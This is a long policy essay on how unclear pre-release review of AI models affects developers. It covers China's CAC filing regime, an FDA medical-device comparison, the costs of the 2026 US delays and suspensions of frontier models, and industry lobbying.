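In July 2023 the Chinese government issued interim measures on generative AI that require a company to assess the security of any service "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" and file it with the authorities. The regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online content. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, explains that the quoted phrase generally covers chatbots and image generators open to the public. Bit Wise based much of this account on interviews in spring 2024 with Chinese lawyers who guide companies through the process.

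China's registration system generally doesn't cover services that only a company's own employees use, according to *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*, a handbook from the consultancy AppInChina. The rules would therefore miss a dangerous model that its developer was still using only in-house. Critics also saw this gap in the American framework.

A company that builds an app on somebody else's registered model can take an easier route and register the app with a local office. By 31 October 2026, local offices had registered 955 such apps and features, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Apps already online must show users the name and filing number of the model they run on.

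### The documents and the tests

The full filing has two stages. A company first registers its algorithm, which is largely a formality. Officials then ask for a second, more demanding filing if the product is for the public. According to Bit Wise, the company has to submit:

- a report on its own security assessment
- the service agreement for users
- the rules its staff followed when labelling training data
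- a list of blocked keywords
- a set of test questions

The company also creates accounts for officials to test the model before launch. If they dislike its answers, the company trains it further and they test it again. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again, though some may repeat this process for a long time.

Developers in China can read the standards for their own tests. A government standards committee, TC260, published the first version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in February 2024. It specifies how large the keyword lists and question banks must be, and it bars developers from building on unregistered foreign models, as Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* pointed out. The AI companies MiniMax and 01.AI helped draft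 the national standard that followed, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Large American developers also edited the White House framework, but in China the drafters' competitors could read the finished standard.

Most of this effort goes into censorship. According to ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, the standard covers 31 risks, but the strictest tests concern political content, such as material that might undermine national unity. The 2024 document also told developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but gave no details. A later draft of the national standard dropped that passage.

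### How long registration takes

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reported that, according to lawyers, many firms now only had to register their security assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators had turned registration into something closer to a licence by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. For public chatbots, the lawyers' accounts support Sheehan, since officials test the model before release and can keep it offline. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide, adds that the regulator may take down services that have not filed, and that app stores must check for compliance before listing a service.

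Approval times are harder to establish. AppInChina's *What is China’s AI Algorithm Filing?* estimates up to 40 working days, or about two months, for the algorithm filing. The second filing can involve several rounds of testing, so it could easily take longer. The vendor Tech Jacks Solutions puts the first provincial review at 10 working days. It also reports that companies consult their provincial office informally before filing, although no rule requires this. Companies that sell help with filing are not neutral sources, so their figures are only a rough guide.

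Apple waited much longer. It introduced Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in June 2024, but could not offer it in mainland China without an approved Chinese partner, according to ChannelNews' *Apple AI Tools Cleared For China Launch With Alibaba And Baidu*. Apple and Alibaba applied in early 2025. The Financial Times reported that their applications had stalled by June and that two people familiar with the matter blamed geopolitical uncertainty, according to iClarified's *Apple AI Launch in China Delayed Amid Approval Roadblocks and Trade Tensions* (2025). The regulator registered the service on 8 July 2026, according to *Apple Intelligence ofrecerá servicios de IA para móviles en China* (2026). Apple had still not announced a launch date, and it needed a further filing, completed in November, to cover tablets and laptops.

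If the Financial Times' sources were right, Apple's delay had little to do with the published tests. A developer can prepare every document on the list and still wait more than a year if officials have another reason not to answer. During the delay, Apple's Chinese rivals put AI features on their phones. Apple's sales don't seem to have suffered much, though, since iPhone shipments in China rose by more than 24 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, before the approval.

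Officials' discretion also affects domestic firms. The lawyers gave Bit Wise conflicting accounts of who starts the second filing and whether provincial offices run tests or just pass documents to Beijing. Officials sometimes applied the rules to products meant only for businesses. One lawyer said the regulator was struggling to keep up and was considering limiting the full process to riskier models.

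### How Chinese developers plan around it

Companies have adapted by talking to officials early, and many build on a registered model to avoid the full filing. Bit Wise raises the possibility that some might also sell to businesses instead of the public, or launch abroad while they wait.

Compulsory review has not stopped companies from launching services. China's regulator had registered 64 by December 2023 and 302 a year later, Cui (2025) reported in China Daily. The total reached 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and 1,245 by 31 October 2026. In September and October, the regulator added 133 services and recorded only one change to an existing filing, so routine updates probably do not lead to a new public entry. David Sacks had worried that small updates would have to wait under the American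 order.

The government publishes only successful filings, so nobody outside it can count the services that developers abandoned or never began. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36kr estimated that only about 45 per cent of the country's 305 models had registered, but 60 of them came from academic institutions that may never have wanted to offer a public service. China was also having an AI boom, and the total might have grown faster without review. The figures show that frequent launches are possible under compulsory review, but they can't show how many launches review delayed or prevented.

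### How the FDA reviews medical devices

The FDA's review of medical devices is a closer match for AI review than its approval of drugs, the comparison Hassett made. Drug trials follow three standard phases. Devices range from pacemakers to breast implants, and the FDA has never found one set of trial rules that suits them all. Reviewers of frontier models face a similar problem.

The FDA's strictest process, premarket approval, applies to high-risk devices such as replacement heart valves. These devices make up about one per cent of those the agency regulates each year. The maker first gets permission to test the device on people and goes over its development plan with the FDA. After the clinical trials, it submits the results with engineering tests and a description of how it will manufacture the device. The agency checks that the application is complete, reviews it and usually sends at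 least two rounds of questions before it decides.

The FDA aims to finish a review within 180 days, or 320 if it consults an expert committee, according to the Johner Institute, a consultancy. The fee in the 2025 fiscal year was $540,783, and small businesses paid a quarter of that. The FDA may miss its targets, but applicants know in advance what the targets are, what the fee is and who will decide.

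### How much longer the first device waits

In *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Dora Stern used FDA records and found that the first device of a kind spent 34 per cent (7.2 months) longer in review than a later one. An earlier version of the study, in Stern's dissertation, *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), gives the method in detail.

Stern studied 847 approved devices whose makers applied between 1977 and 2007. The devices fell into 249 product codes, which the FDA uses to group devices by design and function. For the main estimate, Stern compared the first device in each code with the next one whose maker applied after the FDA had approved the first. Stern adjusted for differences in the company, its experience with the FDA, the medical speciality, the year and any right to faster review.

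Of the first four devices, only the first had a statistically significant delay. Stern found the opposite pattern among 693 drugs, where each later place in the queue added about 2 per cent to the review. An applicant with a new drug knows what trials the agency expects, whereas the maker of a new device may have to guess. The device company Acorn Cardiovascular thought it was close to approval in 2002, but the FDA recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million.

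The first device and those that followed it all went through compulsory premarket approval, so review alone can't explain the first device's extra seven months. But the agency may have asked the first device's maker for more evidence, in which case stricter treatment, rather than confusion about the rules, caused some of the delay.

### Unfamiliar technology or missing criteria

A first device might wait longer either because reviewers don't understand the technology or because nobody has decided how to judge it. Stern used heart devices to try to separate these explanations. The FDA sometimes opens a new product code for a variation on a familiar device, such as an implanted defibrillator with two electrodes in the heart instead of one. Reviewers already know how defibrillators work, so if unfamiliar technology caused the delay, the first device in the new code should not wait much longer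 than usual.

It did wait 5.3 to 7.2 months longer, depending on the comparison. Once Stern accounted for this, being the first device of its broader type, such as the first stent or pacemaker, made no measurable difference. Stern concluded that technological novelty had little to do with the delay.

The data don't fully support that conclusion. There were only eight broad types of device, and the estimate for the first of each type was very imprecise. In the narrower comparison, its margin of error ran from about 13 months shorter to 9 months longer, so unfamiliar technology could still have caused a substantial delay. The result for new product codes is more reliable, and it shows that companies can wait a long time even when the agency knows the technology.

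Stern then looked at what happened after the FDA published criteria for judging particular heart devices. Average review times fell in all four cases.

| Device | Criteria published | Average review before (months) | Average review after (months) | Devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-eluting stents | March 2008 | 15.4 | 8.8 | 9 |
| Catheter ablation devices | August 2008 | 14.3 | 9.4 | 7 |
| Heart valves | January 2010 | 11.8 | 9.0 | 6 |
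| Intravascular stents | April 2010 | 13.5 | 8.0 | 42 |

Reviews might have been getting faster anyway, so Stern matched each device with two similar ones for which the FDA had published no criteria. The most cautious estimate was that publishing criteria shortened reviews by 6.1 months, or about 41 per cent.

This is the best evidence in either comparison that clear criteria matter independently of strictness, but it rests on only 15 applications made after the FDA published its criteria. The FDA chose which devices to write criteria for, and it may have chosen those it had learned to judge well. By the time it published criteria for drug-eluting stents, which are coated with medicine to keep an artery open, it had received five applications and approved four. Matching devices by their place in the queue accounts for some of the FDA's earlier experience, but probably not all.

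This test may also have missed some slow reviews. Stern ended the main sample in 2007 to avoid that problem, but the criteria date from 2008 to 2010, so the test had to use later applications. Publishing the criteria also helps companies learn what to submit and reviewers learn how to assess it. Stern could not tell which effect mattered more, or how much of each delay came from the FDA's requests for more information.

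Stern's study also could not measure whether review discourages companies, because it included only devices that had completed the process, not those that companies gave up on. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) estimated the combined benefit of device testing to patients and producers. They found that American policy was about as strict as it should be, and that Europe, which required less testing, could have benefited from more. Strict review can therefore do more good than harm, at least for devices.

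### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The most obvious difference between medical devices and AI models is speed. *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices* (Rising and Moscovitch, 2015) found that the main clinical trials for 27 innovative devices took a median of three years. OpenAI launched Astra within two months of GPT-5.6's general release. A three-year trial of an AI model would end long after the developer had replaced it.

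The FDA published its criteria for drug-eluting stents in 2008, six years after the first maker applied. Reviewers of AI models might learn faster because they would see new examples much more often, but criteria can also go out of date, and those based on one year's models could miss what the next year's can do.

A device also has an intended use. The FDA reviews whether a heart valve is safe and effective in patients who need one, and doesn't consider unrelated misuse. A frontier model has no single use to test. Chinese officials narrow the problem by concentrating on what a service tells its users, and the June order does so by focusing on cyber ability. Both approaches leave out other dangers, so a model could pass and still be unsafe.

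Above all, AI has no agreed test of safety equivalent to a clinical trial. In a trial, researchers can set the measure of success in advance and count how many patients get better or worse. AI developers can count how many attacks a model's safeguards stop, but nobody has settled how many they must stop. American officials seem to have asked more of Anthropic's safeguards than of OpenAI's. Published rules would have exposed that difference, but to write them, officials would first have had to decide which standard was right.

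Stern's result concerns what an application must contain and how the agency will assess it. A government could publish much of that before researchers agree on what makes a model safe. In China, which has done roughly this, developers know which documents to prepare and how many test questions to write, but the regulator has not officially said what its own testers ask.

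## What unclear rules cost developers and their customers

Stern could measure what missing criteria cost the makers of medical devices because the FDA records when it receives each application and when it decides on it. The US government publishes no such dates for AI models, so evidence of what unclear rules cost AI companies and their customers has to come from company accounts, spending data, forecasts and the few delays that became public. That evidence is fairly good for some costs and almost absent for others.

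### Launch dates that nobody can fix

Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, argued that developers recoup much of a model's training cost in the few months after release (quoted in Willison, 2026). Competitors then catch up and margins shrink, so each week of delay shortens the brief period when a developer earns most from the model.

That period seems to be getting shorter. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker in which the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases was 49 days in the first part of 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. The gap shows how often a company replaces its own models, which is only a stand-in for how long it stays ahead of its rivals.

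Suppose a developer finishes a model on day 0 and expects its lead to last 49 days. It books the launch for day 30, reserves servers for that date and tells its customers. The table compares a review that always takes 30 days with one that is equally likely to take 0 or 60 days.

| Length of review | Launch | Days of lead left |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days, for certain | Day 30 | 19 |
| 0 days (one chance in two) | Day 30 | 19 |
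| 60 days (one chance in two) | Day 60 | 0 |

Both reviews take 30 days on average, but the expected wait for the uncertain one is 45 days, because a slow answer delays the launch and a quick one doesn't bring it forward. This cuts the developer's expected lead from 19 days to 9.5.

The loss comes from booking a launch date in advance. A developer that could launch on the day officials finished would wait 30 days on average under either system, but its lead would average 24.5 days under the uncertain review, compared with 19 under the fixed one. Software sold over the internet is easier to launch at short notice than a phone or a car, so real developers probably lose less than the example suggests.

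GPT-5.6's 13-day delay is the best documented, at about a quarter of the tracker's 49 days. Forkast, a news site, says developers are also delaying or changing launches because they can't tell whether their models will count as covered, but names no company and gives no figures.

More data is available for Europe, although the rules there concerned privacy rather than review before release. In *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), the research organisation GovAI examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11 per cent reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, as did 7 per cent in the UK. The study tentatively attributes 56 of these 68 delayed or withheld releases to regulation, mostly data protection law.

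The EU had more delays than the UK, although their data protection laws are broadly similar. The study suggests that this was because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. The data can't separate the effect of strict enforcement from the effect of uncertainty about the rules. Delays became rarer over time, perhaps because the rules became clearer, but the companies had also become more commercial and better at compliance.

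### Idle staff and computers

The export controls on Anthropic's models kept some people from their work. UBS's *What tighter US frontier model rules could mean for the AI trade*, an investor note written during the suspension, says that British- and Canadian-born researchers in the United States were reportedly locked out of work on frontier models. It doesn't say how many. Commerce let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again after two weeks, so the wasted salaries were probably small for a company of Anthropic's size. UBS worried more that lasting nationality-based limits would drive researchers to laboratories abroad, but there is no documented case of anyone leaving for this reason.

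The evidence that unclear rules leave computers idle is even weaker. Forkast claims that uncertainty forces developers to hold back computing capacity, but again gives no figures. Servers set aside for one model can usually run another, and Anthropic's customers could still use Opus 4.8 while Fable 5 was offline. A developer that had bought machines for a launch could also use them for training or research in the meantime.

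### Compliance work that may be wasted

When rules change quickly, companies may pay to comply with one version and then have to start again. During the suspension, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that businesses using controlled models might need safeguards to avoid exporting the service themselves. They might have to check whether foreign employees or contractors could reach a model through an internal tool, or whether an automated system was sending it code. A customer that began this work on 13 June would have been preparing for a rule that Commerce withdrew 17 days later.

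Developers also risk duplicating work. The August framework reportedly requires access logs and secure storage, the September accord requires an outside auditor, and two of the bills in Congress would introduce independent verifiers. These checks would probably cover some of the same systems, and a developer can't assume that passing one will count towards another. Nobody has published an estimate of the cost.

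Customers also pay for precautions against delays. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, 2026), written by lawyers at Fenwick, advises businesses not to promise products that depend on getting a new model on the day it is released. It also recommends building software that can switch between models, which takes engineering time even if no delay happens. If a developer has fixed a known flaw in its next model, a 30-day hold leaves customers with the flaw for another month, and smaller firms may have to take engineers off other work to get around it.

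But Hayes and colleagues point out that a delay usually affects every customer at once. A business that has to wait falls behind only if a competitor gets early access as a trusted partner, or if it urgently needs something in the new model. For most customers, then, which companies become trusted partners matters more than how long the review takes.

### Customers who wait or buy elsewhere

The five senators who warned in August that customers would turn to Chinese models also expected customers to delay deployment and keep American models out of critical work. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) reports, however, that Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought companies chose Chinese models mainly because they were cheap and easy to adapt. He agreed that Trump's "helter-skelter approach" had a chilling effect, but he also saw risks in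 relying on China, where officials were reportedly discussing whether to deny foreigners the most advanced models.

The timing supports Bresnick's point about price. UBS reported in mid-June that Chinese models accounted for about 61 per cent of use among the top ten models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, up from under 1.2 per cent in late 2024. Nearly all of this growth came before the export controls.

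American businesses as a group kept buying AI. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half were paying for it by September, after a steady rise since ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) found that AI spending by customers of the payments company Ramp reached a new peak in October, although it grew only 1.65 per cent that month. Some buyers, such as foreign governments or banks, could still have held back despite the overall rise, but there is no public record of a customer postponing a purchase because of the review rules.

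Fable 5 sold rather poorly after its return. According to IT之家's *7月美国AI消费* (2026), a Chinese report on Ramp's data, American firms spent about three-quarters as much on it in July as on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on general sale for only 23 days of the month. Yet 43.5 per cent of firms paid for Anthropic's products, compared with 39.7 per cent for OpenAI's. Some buyers may have been wary of a model that the government had just taken offline. But price could explain the weak sales just as well, because Fable cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models and more than Sol, and Anthropic changed Fable's price several times that month.

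### Investors who want more for the risk

Investors may pay less for a company's shares if they fear unpredictable government action. The day after the controls began, Fortune (2026) suggested that investors might lose enthusiasm for Anthropic's planned share sale. A recent funding round had valued the company at $965 billion. In its prospectus, Anthropic later warned that officials could impose similar restrictions again and damage its reputation with customers and investors, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is poor evidence of a loss.

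FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compares FutureSearch's forecasts from before and after the order. The central estimates barely changed, and FutureSearch still expected Anthropic to have annualised revenue of about $93 billion in May 2027 and to sell shares around December 2026. But the low end of its valuation range fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, and the late end of its range for the sale moved from May 2027 to April 2028. After Commerce lifted the controls, the low end of the valuation range recovered to about $720 billion. These are one forecaster's judgements, but they show how an order can worry investors without changing what they think will most likely happen.

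Anthropic's share sale went better than FutureSearch had expected. The company priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above its $70 to $78 range, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). It raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Investors may still have paid less because of the risk of another order, but nobody can observe what they would have paid without that risk.

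### When it pays to wait

Officials delayed launches and showed they could take a product off the market overnight, yet investment in the industry continued. Economic theory helps explain this. Ben Bernanke argued in a 1983 paper that when a company can't recover the money it puts into a project, it has a reason to wait for more information before investing, even if the project already looks profitable. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the idea in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*.

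Suppose a project costs $100 million, which the company can't recover once it's spent. The project is equally likely to return $160 million, if the government adopts a favourable rule, or $60 million, if it doesn't. The average return is $110 million, so investing now is worth $10 million on average.

The company could instead wait a year, learn the rule and invest only if it is favourable. It would gain $60 million half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $30 million. Because the gain comes a year later, it is worth about $27 million today at a 10 per cent discount rate. Waiting is better because it avoids the $40 million loss under the unfavourable rule.

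| Situation | Return | Value of investing now | Value of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear rule | $160m or $60m | $10m | $27m |
| Clear rule with the same average | $110m | $10m | $9m |
| Clear and strict rule | $60m | Loss of $40m | Nothing |
| Unclear rule and a fast rival | $160m or $60m now, at most $96m later | $10m | Nothing |

If the rule were clear and the average return were the same, the company would invest at once, so uncertainty alone can delay a project. But a clear rule that was also strict would stop the company from ever building, whereas under the unclear rule it would build half the time, after waiting a year.

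In the last case, a rival gets ahead during the year, and the project returns less than it costs even under a favourable rule, so a company that waited has missed its chance. In this example, waiting stops being worthwhile once it cuts the return under a favourable rule from $160 million to below $122 million.

Frontier developers seem to be in a similar position. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic states in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless its models help build better ones. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that the company had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases by November, nearly all for computing. Anthropic presumably signed some of these contracts before June, so the total doesn't show how much it committed after the controls.

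Investors may also have expected the trouble to pass. In June, UBS doubted that tight restrictions would last and expected any harm to the sector to be marginal. It also described a worse case, in which lasting controls discouraged developers from training new models. Training uses about half of all AI computing. Ball made the related point that companies build data centres on the assumption that they can sell to the whole world. A permanent list of 100 approved customers would have been a much bigger threat to investment than an 18-day suspension.

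Delaying a launch is a different decision from delaying a data centre, because a short wait does less harm and the answer comes soon. On 18 June FutureSearch's median forecast was that Fable would return on 22 July, 40 days after the order. If OpenAI had expected an order against GPT-5.6 to last as long, a 13-day wait would have lost less time on average than an open launch once the chance of an order passed about one in three. Five days later FutureSearch moved its forecast up to 9 July, which raises that threshold to nearly one in two. There is no evidence that OpenAI made this calculation, but on these numbers a developer could sensibly hold back a model while continuing to build data centres.

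### Evidence from other industries

In *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (2016), Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis built an index of policy uncertainty by counting newspaper articles that mention the economy, policy and uncertainty together. They found that when the index rises, companies that depend heavily on government spending cut investment and hiring more than others do. This comparison helps rule out a general slump as the cause. They also found that national investment and output tend to fall after the index rises, but this is weaker evidence, because a war or financial crisis can both raise the index and hurt companies directly.

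Elections provide a cleaner test of whether uncertainty causes companies to wait, because many countries hold them on fixed dates whatever the state of the economy. In *Political Uncertainty and Corporate Investment Cycles* (2012), Brandon Julio and Youngsuk Yook found that companies invested 4.8 per cent less on average in years with a national election than in other years, which makes that explanation more likely. But companies usually know what day an election will be decided, and AI developers in 2026 had no such date to wait for.

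In *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, a Brookings Institution commentary, Vinals Musquera and Brennen (2026) review research on several industries, including Stern's device study. They conclude that uncertainty consistently discourages investment, especially by smaller firms, while regulation itself has mixed effects. They warn that causes are hard to identify in studies of regulation, because rules usually change along with the economy and politics, and measures such as patents and research spending capture only part of innovation.

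The same problems affect studies of uncertainty, which Vinals Musquera and Brennen treat less sceptically. One of their examples concerns monetary policy, which affects companies partly through the cost of borrowing, so we can learn little from it about AI review. They also cite a study of 61 countries which found that companies heavily exposed to the EU lost an average of 8 per cent of profits after its data protection regulation took effect. Small technology firms lost more, while large IT providers had no significant decline. The regulation imposed new duties and also left companies unsure how to comply, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from each.

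These findings probably apply better to a small AI firm with limited cash than to Anthropic or OpenAI. Most companies in such studies don't expect a rival to overtake them within two months.

### Checking the forecast against the accounts

In June, Saif Khan forecast a near-moratorium on launches that would soon hurt companies' income. Commerce lifted the controls on Anthropic within days, so the forecast was never fully tested, but the available figures give some idea of the damage. Anthropic's figures come mainly from *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026), which covers the company's amended prospectus. The others come from *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026), which relays Financial Times reporting.

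| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's quarterly revenue | $11.6 billion (April to June) | $17.0 billion (July to September) |
| Anthropic's annualised revenue | $47 billion (May) | $65 billion (July), $81 billion (end of October) |
| Anthropic's operating result | Profit of $974 million (April to June) | Loss of $567 million (July to September) |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | About $30 billion (end of June) | Over $40 billion (August) |

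Annualised revenue is a recent month's revenue projected over a whole year. Anthropic multiplies usage fees from the past 28 days by 13 and monthly subscription fees by 12. The May and July figures come from before and after the suspension, so they show that sales recovered quickly but not how far they dropped in June.

Anthropic's operating result got worse, as Khan's forecast implied, but Ehsan gives no cause for the loss. The suspension happened in the earlier quarter, which was profitable, and a company spending so much on computing could easily post a loss for reasons unrelated to review.

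The direct cost of the two delays can be roughly estimated. Ramp data reproduced by Willison put Fable at 8 per cent of spending on Anthropic's models in July. If Fable had held the same share in June, and none of its users had switched to another Anthropic model, 18 days offline would have cost about $180 million, less than 2 per cent of the quarter's revenue. The true figure was probably lower because many users went back to Opus 4.8.

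OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 35 per cent during the summer, and the Financial Times' sources credited the launch of GPT-5.6 with lifting the company's performance. If the launch caused the whole rise, and the full increase would otherwise have begun 13 days sooner, the delay cost OpenAI about $370 million in revenue. This estimate is also probably too high, because other products contributed to the rise and new customers arrive gradually.

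No one has published a count of frontier releases from June to December to compare with the tracker's figure. Anthropic launched Opus 5 on 24 July, 45 days after Fable. OpenAI released Astra no more than 62 days after GPT-5.6 became generally available. Two gaps are too few to establish a trend, but they are close enough to the earlier median of 49 days to rule out anything like the moratorium Khan described. Fortune had speculated in June that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions to a similar order. OpenAI did restrict that launch, but only for two weeks.

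Developers also delay models for their own reasons. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic announced the delay on 30 November so that researchers could develop new protections, and that Amodei said he might extend it. Six weeks is more than twice as long as the government kept Fable offline. A count of late launches would have to separate delays that developers chose from those that officials caused.

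### The case for flexible rules

Governments can also gain from waiting. A law is hard to undo, so legislators who write one before they understand the technology take a risk much like that of the company with the $100 million project. Trump's first draft order allowed reviews of up to 90 days. If Congress had made a 90-day review compulsory in May, OpenAI would have had to wait far longer to release GPT-5.6 than it did.

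Reviewing models case by case could also save developers time. Suppose nine models in ten need no review and the tenth needs 60 days. A flat 30-day rule would delay every model by 30 days, while case-by-case review would delay them by an average of six. Altman called the review of GPT-5.6 "a very productive process", according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), though he had just won a wide release and would need the same officials again. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, told Axios there was "far too much confusion" in the White House's vetting.

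Developers get this saving only if they know early which kind of model they have. A cautious developer that can't tell will plan for 60 days every time, which is worse than the flat rule. Officials could avoid this by publishing their criteria and deadlines and revising them on set dates. Vinals Musquera and Brennen recommend pilot programmes and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision before the final rules take effect, but not as a substitute for stable law.

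The benefits of flexible review are harder to measure than its costs. On the generous assumptions above, the suspension of Fable and the delay to GPT-5.6 cost their developers about $550 million in sales. Preventing one serious attack on a bank or power grid could be worth more than that. But the government has not published evidence that the suspension or the delay prevented an attack, or that publishing its criteria would have weakened protection.

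## How companies lobby when the rules are unclear

A company that faces an unclear rule can try to influence it, and lobbying costs little compared with the sales a developer can lose because of an official's decision. On a generous estimate, each day that Fable 5 was offline in June cost Anthropic about $10 million in sales, nearly three times what the company spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. Finding out which official would decide, and asking for an answer without provoking a new restriction, were harder than paying for lobbying.

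### What companies told Politico in June

Politico published interviews with executives and industry representatives on 27 June 2026, the day after OpenAI began its restricted launch of GPT-5.6. The Next Web and PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) relay them. Executives at frontier developers considered the administration's case-by-case approach more damaging than anything Biden had proposed. One called it "a de facto European-style licensing regime".

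The companies wanted clearer rules but feared that pressing the White House too hard for them could bring export controls or some other penalty. An adviser who works with major developers said it felt as if they were "walking on eggshells". The fear was reasonable, because Fable 5 was still blocked at the time and officials had not said why. But neither account of the interviews mentions a company that officials had punished for asking about the rules.

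The developers were not silent, either. Anthropic and OpenAI had both publicly criticised the government's handling of their models that month.

A trade association can ask for things that a single company would rather not request itself. Paul Lekas heads public policy at the Software and Information Industry Association, whose members include leading AI companies. He told Politico that there was "a real need for a formal process" and that the industry was preparing "a coordinated push for an actual framework". He wanted Washington to put the framework into an executive order or a law. He also warned that the unpredictable treatment would continue if AI companies could not agree on a standard approach to safety.

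The companies had trouble agreeing because they wanted different things. In May they had apparently disagreed about whether CAISI or the intelligence agencies should lead the review, and in the autumn they were still far apart on licensing and open-weight models. A formal but secret process could also have met Lekas's request. Five weeks after the interviews, the White House completed a framework that only invited companies could read.

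### Finding the official who decides

When nobody knows which official will decide, a company has a reason to approach all of them. Between April and June, Anthropic's lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The company might need so many contacts because several agencies can be involved in one decision. With the export controls, Amazon's warning went to the Treasury, the NSA was reportedly pressing for controls, and Commerce sent the letter.

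OpenAI dealt with two White House offices and at least two cabinet secretaries over GPT-5.6. Axios reported that the agencies in such negotiations were "sometimes at odds", so a company could not rely on an understanding with one of them. Lutnick reportedly wanted every relevant part of the government to approve the model, which gave each a chance to object.

This approach favours companies with large staffs. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI had a total of 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026. The total rose to 324 in the second quarter, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Thirty-one of them worked for outside firms that represented at least two of the six companies, so they could compare what officials had told different clients.

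Opponents of a policy can also skip the agencies and go to the president, as Sacks did when he called Trump on the morning of the planned signing in May. According to Kahn, people also tried to get Vice President Vance's staff to raise concerns with Trump. A late appeal works best against an unpublished draft, because the president can drop it without a written explanation. But the gain may be small. Trump signed a nearly identical order twelve days after Sacks's call, with a shorter review window.

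Chief executives can speak to the president directly. On 17 June, while Anthropic's models were offline, the heads of AI companies talked to Trump at the G7 summit about a possible global forum for AI standards. Axios observed that when rules are unclear, a company's fortunes can depend on "personalities and broader politics" as well as on policy.

Some executives also have a formal role. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang, Oracle's Larry Ellison and the investor Marc Andreessen sit on a White House advisory council on AI. It presents these seats as influence the industry bought. A seat provides access, but Issue One does not report what advice the four gave on reviewing models. Its list does not include the heads of Anthropic or OpenAI, the two developers whose launches the government restricted.

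### Joining tests and hiring insiders

Developers can also shape a rule by taking part in the tests that come before it. Officials who have no criteria yet may adopt what cooperative companies already do. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements with CAISI the day after the first reports of a formal review, although they had presumably been negotiating for some time. OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington while officials examined GPT-5.6. During the same weeks, officials were discussing benchmarks and timelines with companies.

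Fortune reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic edited the draft framework in late July. By then, all three had given models to the government to examine before release. Their participation may have earned them a say, but officials would probably have consulted them anyway because they had some of the most advanced models. Microsoft and xAI also had testing agreements, and neither is known to have edited the draft.

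Former officials become more valuable when the rules depend on judgement instead of published text that a lawyer can interpret. They are better placed to predict what the officials they worked with will accept. OpenAI hired the former Trump adviser Dean Ball as head of strategic futures from 6 July, three days before GPT-5.6's general release. His job title suggests a broader role than lobbying, and there is no evidence that he took part in the talks about GPT-5.6.

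*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, measures what such connections are worth by following lobbyists who had worked for members of Congress. When a senator left office, the revenue of lobbyists who had worked for that senator fell by 24 per cent on average. The lobbyists knew as much about policy as before, so the fall mostly reflects the loss of a contact.

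Political contacts can also become a liability after an election. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, Sacks accused Anthropic of retaining liberal staff to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda".

### Moving between the White House, Congress and the states

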